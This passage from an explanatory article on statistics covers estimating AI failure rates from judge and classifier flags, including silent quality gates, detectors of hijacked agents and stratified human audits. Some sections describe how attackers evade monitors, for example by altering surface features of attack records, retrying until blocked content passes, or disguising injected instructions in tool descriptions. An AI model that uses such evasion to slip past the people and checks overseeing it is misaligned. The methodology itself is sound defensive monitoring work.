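When both models share the same error rates, the FPR cancels and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The judge had already put the wrong model ahead, and dividing by J = 0.38 made that model's false lead about 2.6 times as large. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval did not contain the true lead of 4.8 points.

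Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, which correctly indicated a problem with using a shared correction. In maths, the interval for the difference included zero for both judges, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 significantly behind even though the models were practically tied. With Mistral Large, the estimated gap was 8.9 points.

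For rare failures, even an excellent J can be misleading. The prevalence term in the bias formula is then close to zero, so the bias is approximately the difference in FPR divided by J. Suppose the running classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.5% on the old chatbot, and 80.1% and 0.6% on the new one. J is 0.795 for both, so the diagnostic shows no difference. But if the new chatbot has halved the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the shared correction gives 0.18%, and the improvement looks like a large deterioration. Even a 0.04-point rise in the FPR would hide the improvement entirely. The developer should therefore compare the two FPRs directly and judge the difference against the expected failure rate.

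*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applies the adjusted count to a less common outcome, authoritarian responses from 17 language models. The estimated rates on realistic political prompts ranged from about 1% to 8%. Because such responses were rare, the researchers oversampled judge-flagged responses for human labelling, then reweighted the results to match the full set. For another part of the benchmark, they used three judges and counted a response as authoritarian only if all three agreed. This gave a TPR of 38% and an FPR of 3%, so J was 0.35. At that J, a one-point difference in FPR between two models creates a spurious difference of nearly three points in their estimated rates.

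For the realistic prompts, Einwiller and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on 80% of 296 labelled responses to achieve the very low FPR that they say rare outcomes require. That leaves only about 59 responses for an independent test. Even if all of them were harmless and the judge flagged none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5% on the FPR, which is higher than many of the estimated rates.

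### Bounding the judge's error rates

With few labels, a developer may not know the judge's error rates precisely but may be able to rule out implausible values. Shen and colleagues use this idea in constrained maximum likelihood estimation. The method finds the prevalence, TPR and FPR that together make the human labels and the judge's verdicts most probable, with the TPR and FPR restricted to set bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled items, so they tighten as the developer adds labels.

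Bounds on the judge's error rates reduce the variance of the estimate but bias it if the true rates lie outside them. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and the influence-function estimator. The improvement was similar when estimating how often the chatbot Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. A second version, which groups items by the judge's confidence and sets separate bounds for each group, reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and more than 30% on the Alpaca-7B test. The gains were largest when few labels were available.

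Shen and colleagues also analysed the bias that arises if the developer fixes the error rates at slightly wrong values. This bias doesn't shrink with more data, and at a prevalence of 0.1% an error in the FPR adds 999 times as much bias as an equal error in the TPR. They conclude that accurate FPR bounds are especially important because modern language models rarely fail.

The default bounds don't help when the labelled sample contains no failures. With 300 random labels, the interval for the TPR runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which is just the middle 75% of the flat prior. If the judge flagged one of the 300 harmless conversations, the interval for the FPR is about 0.2% to 1.2%. That interval includes 0.58%, an FPR that would explain every flag in the traffic, so the most probable prevalence is zero.

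Bounds from outside evidence could be more useful. If the developer knew that the TPR was between 70% and 90% and the FPR between 0.45% and 0.55%, a flag rate of 0.58% would imply a prevalence between 0.03% and 0.19%. Knowing the TPR exactly would only narrow this range to 0.04% to 0.16%. But establishing those FPR bounds with 95% confidence would take about 76,000 labelled harmless conversations.

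## Failures the detector misses: a silent judge and adversaries who adapt

Any estimate based on a detector's flags assumes that the detector catches a known share of failures. That share can fall to zero without warning. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality gate that passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers found 23 defects. The share can also fall because people learn to avoid detection, and the flag rate may then stay the same while failures become more common. The main remedy is to label a random sample of items the detector did not flag.

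### A gate that passed every conversation

Zhang and colleagues studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. They tested it on generated conversations with five to nine user turns. A language-model judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could note a suspected bug. A separate gate then passed or failed the conversation. Human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls.

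The reviewers identified nine recurring problems in a batch of 31 conversations, and Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two, a recall of 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In the batch of 100, the gate caught none of the 23 defects, which puts its recall below about 14%. By their numbering, the 31 conversations are also part of the 100, where the gate failed no conversations, so its two catches probably came from a separate log of low judge scores. In a later batch of 160 conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues and confirmed 85, and the gate again missed the recurring problems among them.

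The lack of flags from the gate is little evidence about the judge's ability, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The scoring scheme had no category for such problems, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and the gate passed all 220 conversations. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had stopped responding, so correcting that flag rate would not have produced an estimate of quality defects.

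### Why a correction cannot start from zero flags

If the flag rate is exactly zero, the flag-rate equation becomes

TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence) = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so both must be zero. If some conversations are failures and others are not, TPR and FPR are both zero. The adjusted count is then zero divided by zero, and every prevalence fits the data equally well. A developer who uses error rates from an earlier test gets an estimate of zero if the assumed FPR was zero and a negative estimate otherwise.

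Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero flag rate cannot put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human data. This is true of their gate but too strong as a general rule. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a flag put the flag rate below about 3%. With a known TPR of 20%, the prevalence would then be below about 15%. However, a TPR of 20% is hard to reconcile with the batch of 100. If the 23 defects were in 23 different conversations and the gate had an independent 20% chance of catching each, it would have had a 0.6% chance of missing them all. A zero flag rate can bound the prevalence only if someone has measured the TPR on the kinds of failure that now occur.

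The same limitation applies to *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a survey of servers that connect AI applications to external tools. Its pattern-based scanner checked 14,353 servers and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the AI model. The 95% upper bound of 0.027% covers only instructions that match the scanner's patterns. As Kraishan acknowledges, the scanner would miss disguised instructions, which are the kind a competent attacker would use.

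### How evasion biases the adjusted count

Some failures are caused by people who want them to go unnoticed, such as a user seeking prohibited help or an attacker who plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. When these people change their methods, failures no longer have the same distribution as those in the validation set. This violates the label shift assumption, so the TPR measured on that set no longer applies.

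Suppose that harmless traffic stays the same, so the FPR doesn't change. The flag rate minus the FPR now equals the true prevalence times (new TPR − FPR). The developer still divides by the old difference, which gives

estimate = true prevalence × (new TPR − FPR) / (assumed TPR − FPR).

The table applies this to a million conversations in the running example. The developer assumes a TPR of 80% in every row.

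| True prevalence | Actual TPR | Flagged | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 5,795 | 0.10% |
| 0.2% | 80% | 6,590 | 0.20% |
| 0.2% | 40% | 5,790 | 0.10% |
| 0.2% | 10% | 5,190 | 0.02% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 4,990 | −0.001% |

In the third row, failures have doubled and the TPR has halved. The flagged total falls by five, and the developer reports no change. This can happen even if only the new failures are harder to detect. If the classifier detects the original 1,000 failures as well as before and misses all of another 1,000, the average TPR is 40%.

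This error is harder to discover when failures are rare, because measuring the new TPR requires examples of the new failures. These occur in one conversation in a thousand, and the classifier does not help find them.

More unlabelled traffic doesn't solve the problem either. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on new unlabelled data without assuming something about how the data have changed. A method that is correct under label shift gives a wrong answer under covariate shift. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but identical inputs keep the same chance of being failures. Evasion can violate both assumptions if the detector's inputs capture only part of what makes a conversation harmful.

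### Error rates on unfamiliar attacks

Even without an adversary, a detector may not keep the TPR its developer intended. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that look for signs of an attack in records of an agent's tool calls. They set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. One of them, a neural network, caught only 68.2% of other attacks from the same synthetic benchmark. Its FPR was 4.5%, so an adjusted count that assumed a TPR of 80% would be about 16% too low.

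The results also depended on the type of harmless session. A simpler detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those built to resemble attacks. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if every harmless session were ordinary, 3.9% if every one resembled an attack, and 7.6% in the benchmark's own mix, where 27% of harmless sessions did. The effect on a prevalence estimate is larger. A developer who measured the false positive rate only on ordinary harmless sessions and applied it to the benchmark's mix would estimate an attack rate of 13% instead of 2%.

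Abbasi and colleagues then altered one superficial feature of the attack records that an attacker could control. The neural network's TPR fell from 68.2% to zero, and the simpler detector's fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. The simpler detector's FPR was 19.2%, so it now flagged attacks less often than harmless sessions, and an increase in attacks would lower its overall flag rate. The experiment shows that a TPR can collapse, but not how far real attackers would reduce it. The researchers didn't check whether the altered attacks would still work, and they didn't test an attacker who adapted to a detector. Only one of the eleven published evaluations they reviewed tested such an attacker.

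Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied failures that are unfamiliar rather than deliberately evasive. They built a monitoring layer for the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 and kept ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, out of the layer's initial training. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of harmful material, depending on which category they added to the traffic. A single TPR for all harm would therefore become wrong if the mix of categories changed, even if the classifier performed as before on each one.

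### What drift tests on scores can detect

A drift test, such as Lipton and colleagues' comparison of predicted labels, can detect only changes that affect the classifier's outputs. In the example above, the flagged total changed by five, while chance alone typically changes it by about 100 from one period to the next.

Comparing all the scores can reveal more than comparing flags if the new failures receive unusual scores. But if the additional 1,000 failures have the same score distribution as harmless conversations, the overall distribution stays exactly as it was before the failures doubled, and no amount of traffic would reveal them.

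Even when the scores do differ, the test can miss a small change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the gap between the two periods' score distributions, which can't exceed the share of traffic that has changed. With a million conversations in each period, a test at the 5% level needs a gap of about 0.19 percentage points. A new attack in 0.1% of traffic can produce a gap of at most 0.1 points, and each period would need almost four million conversations for a gap of that size to reach the threshold. A test restricted to high scores is more sensitive to ordinary failures, but failures that successfully evade the detector score below that range.

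Most published experiments test much larger changes. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of drift tests on images, reports that a shift was hard to detect when only 10% of the new items were anomalous. Sandoval and Topcu gradually raised the share of traffic from each withheld category to 30%. Their monitor, which uses the classifier's internal state, detected the change in all 100 runs, but by the first alarm the median attack share was 11.5% and about 420 items from the new category had arrived. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores also detected every attack, at a median share of 13.4%. It raised no alarms in 90 streams without attacks, compared with 14 for their monitor.

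Scores are a weak signal partly because a classifier can score the harmful items it passes as clearly safe. On the same traffic, a correction layer that used Llama-Guard-3's internal state identified 34.6% of the harmful items the classifier had passed, while a version that used only the score identified 9.9%.

Updating the baseline can also make the detector miss later attacks. Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of attacks, adding each attack to the baseline after a successful repair. In two of them, a later attack raised no alarm. Earlier attack material already made up 54% of the baseline in one and 43% in the other. Without an alarm, the procedure collected no labels, so it could not show whether the new material was doing harm.

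An alarm doesn't show that failures have increased, either. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, examined four datasets on which accuracy changed too little to count as harmful. All five standard shift detectors still easily distinguished the new data from the old. A developer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to label more conversations, but keep labelling even without one.

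### A lower bound on prevalence

Flags can still limit the true rate from below. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes this approach to early COVID-19 data, replacing exact assumptions about tests with a range of credible values. For a chatbot, suppose that the FPR is known and unchanged but the TPR could be anything. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, and putting that value in the adjusted count gives the lowest possible prevalence:

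prevalence ≥ (flag rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

After the evasion in the example, the lower bound on prevalence is (0.579% − 0.5%) / 99.5%, or about 0.08%. This bound is correct but loose, since the true rate is 0.2%. An upper bound requires a minimum TPR. If the developer could be sure that the classifier still caught at least 20% of failures, the prevalence would be at most 0.41%. Without a minimum, the flags are compatible with any prevalence from 0.08% to 100%.

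The lower bound is only as reliable as the estimate of the FPR. With 2,000 harmless validation conversations, the uncertainty about the FPR is larger than the 0.08 percentage points left after the subtraction, so the developer can't rule out a failure rate of zero. Even with the 790,000 from the earlier label budget, the 95% lower limit would be about 0.06%. The FPR may also change as attacks change. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools their neural network had learned, its FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

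Measuring precision on a random sample of current flags avoids the assumption about the FPR. The flag rate times this precision is also a lower bound on the prevalence. In the example it is again 0.08%, and labelling 1,000 flags gives a standard error of about 0.006 percentage points. Kraishan used this method, labelling 42 findings in each of seven categories. The confirmed share ranged from 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a server, to 93% for unpinned dependencies. The correction lowered the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Kraishan calls this figure conservative because it does not add back missed cases.

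### Auditing flagged and unflagged items separately

To estimate the full rate, people also have to label a random sample of unflagged items. The estimated prevalence is then the average of the failure rates in the flagged and unflagged groups, weighted by each group's share of traffic, as in Chen and colleagues' estimator for a yes-or-no judge. This method doesn't need the TPR or FPR, because the detector only divides the traffic into two groups and random sampling within each group makes the estimate unbiased. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about audits that group a model's answers by its stated confidence. Badly calibrated confidence figures can still be useful, as long as they separate groups with different error rates.

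Write F for the flagged share, a and b for the failure rates among flagged and unflagged items, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of labels in the two groups. The variance is

F² × a(1 − a)/n₁ + (1 − F)² × b(1 − b)/n₂.

The next table compares three ways to use 11,000 labels, before and after the evasion in the example. The adjusted count is calculated as if the assumed TPR of 80% were known.

| Use of the labels | Standard error before (true rate 0.1%) | Average estimate after (true rate 0.2%) | Standard error after |
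|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged | 0.015 points | 0.2% | 0.035 points |
| Random sample of all traffic | 0.030 points | 0.2% | 0.043 points |
| Harmless items, for the adjusted count | 0.085 points | 0.1% | 0.085 points |

Splitting the audit between flagged and unflagged cases gives half the standard error of a random sample while the classifier works well. This advantage shrinks after the evasion because more of the failures are in the large unflagged group, but the estimate stays unbiased. The audit also detects the evasion much better than a drift test does. On average, the 10,000 labeled cases from the unflagged group should contain two failures before the evasion and twelve after it. A developer who investigates after finding six or more failures in that group would have about a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 98% chance of noticing the change.

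If an audit finds no failures among the unflagged items, the variance formula assigns zero uncertainty to that group, as it did for Stanford's 30 negative samples. An exact binomial limit would allow for up to about 0.03 points of missed failures.

The unflagged group also accounted for most of the uncertainty in *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which audited the reference answers in a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Experts found defects in 40 of 73 flagged answers, in 8 of 40 that an earlier check had examined but not flagged, and in 3 of 40 that it had never examined. The 95% interval for the overall defect rate was 12.2% to 22.8%, and the never-examined group contributed three quarters of the variance.

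Neyman's rule, a standard way to divide labels among groups, gives each group a number proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested a design based on this rule in simulated audits of online comments that people had already labelled. The design's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time in 12 settings, compared with 47 for uniform random sampling.

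A small miss rate among unflagged items can still mean many missed failures. Kraishan inspected 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two, or 1.7%. If those files were a random sample of the roughly 244,000 unflagged files, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000, nearly as many as its 4,719 findings, which include false positives. The 95% interval for the miss rate, 0.5% to 5.9%, gives a range of about 1,200 to 14,400 files. The scanner's recall of at least 94% within the labelled sample looks much better because flagged findings make up most of that sample.

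### When auditors miss failures too

An audit treats human labels as the truth, but people also have a TPR and an FPR. Suppose that, in the example after the evasion, auditors recognise all 800 flagged failures but only half of the 1,200 unflagged ones. The audit would then estimate 0.14% instead of 0.2%. If auditors recognised none of the unflagged ones, the estimate would fall to 0.08%, the same as the lower bound.

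Zhang and colleagues had two annotators independently label 80 of the agent's conversations. One marked 15 as defective and the other marked 9, including 8 that both marked. Of the eight conversations that only one annotator marked, seven had defects that the other had missed. If the annotators' misses were independent and all their findings were correct, the total would be about 15 × 9 / 8, or 17, only one more than the 16 they found between them. But a second careful reader is more likely to miss a defect that the first one missed, and both may miss a failure designed to look harmless, so this calculation is least reliable for deceptive failures.

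*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) examines the same problem in medicine. If the reference test makes errors and researchers cannot determine a new test's error rates exactly, they can only bound the prevalence that the new test implies. Similarly, suppose auditors report a failure rate of 0.1%. If they never mark harmless items as failures and catch at least half of the real ones, the true rate is between 0.1% and 0.2%.

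Auditors' false positives are easier to correct than the failures they miss. If auditors wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 2,000, they add 0.05 percentage points to the estimate, more than the 0.02 points that unflagged failures contribute before the evasion. But they would mark only about seven of the 10,000 unflagged conversations as failures, and a second reviewer can check those quickly, whereas finding missed failures means rereading the other 9,993. The developer can insert known failures into the audit to measure how many the auditors catch, though this tests them only on kinds of failure that someone has already recognised. Auditors also need enough context, because many of the ordering agent's defects could be seen only by comparing several turns or checking its replies against the cart.

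### Counting failures with the detector that blocks them

Using the same detector to block failures and to count them makes evasion more likely. Attackers learn from each blocked attempt that something in it triggered the detector, and from each successful one what to repeat. Retries also distort the count, even when people learn nothing from them. If 1,000 people each retry until they succeed, and the detector independently blocks 80% of attempts, they will make about 5,000 attempts, of which about 4,000 will be blocked. If they then learn to succeed the first time, the blocks disappear and the platform appears safer, although just as many people get what they want.

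Blocking also changes which failures matter, because only the missed ones reach users. If a platform blocks every flagged conversation in the running example, the remaining traffic contains no flags, like the traffic that passed the ordering agent's gate. Before the evasion, 200 failures reach users, or 0.02% of the remaining conversations. Afterwards, 1,200 do, or 0.12%. That is a sixfold increase, yet the platform blocks five fewer conversations.

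Enforcement teams may also lower a detector's threshold during an attack or retrain it on newly discovered failures, and each change alters the error rates that an adjusted count depends on. A second classifier that only measures and never blocks gives attackers no direct feedback, but methods that evade the first may also evade the second. Random audits help because changing a failure's content can't reduce its chance of selection in a simple random sample, though an attacker can still make the failure look harmless to a reviewer.
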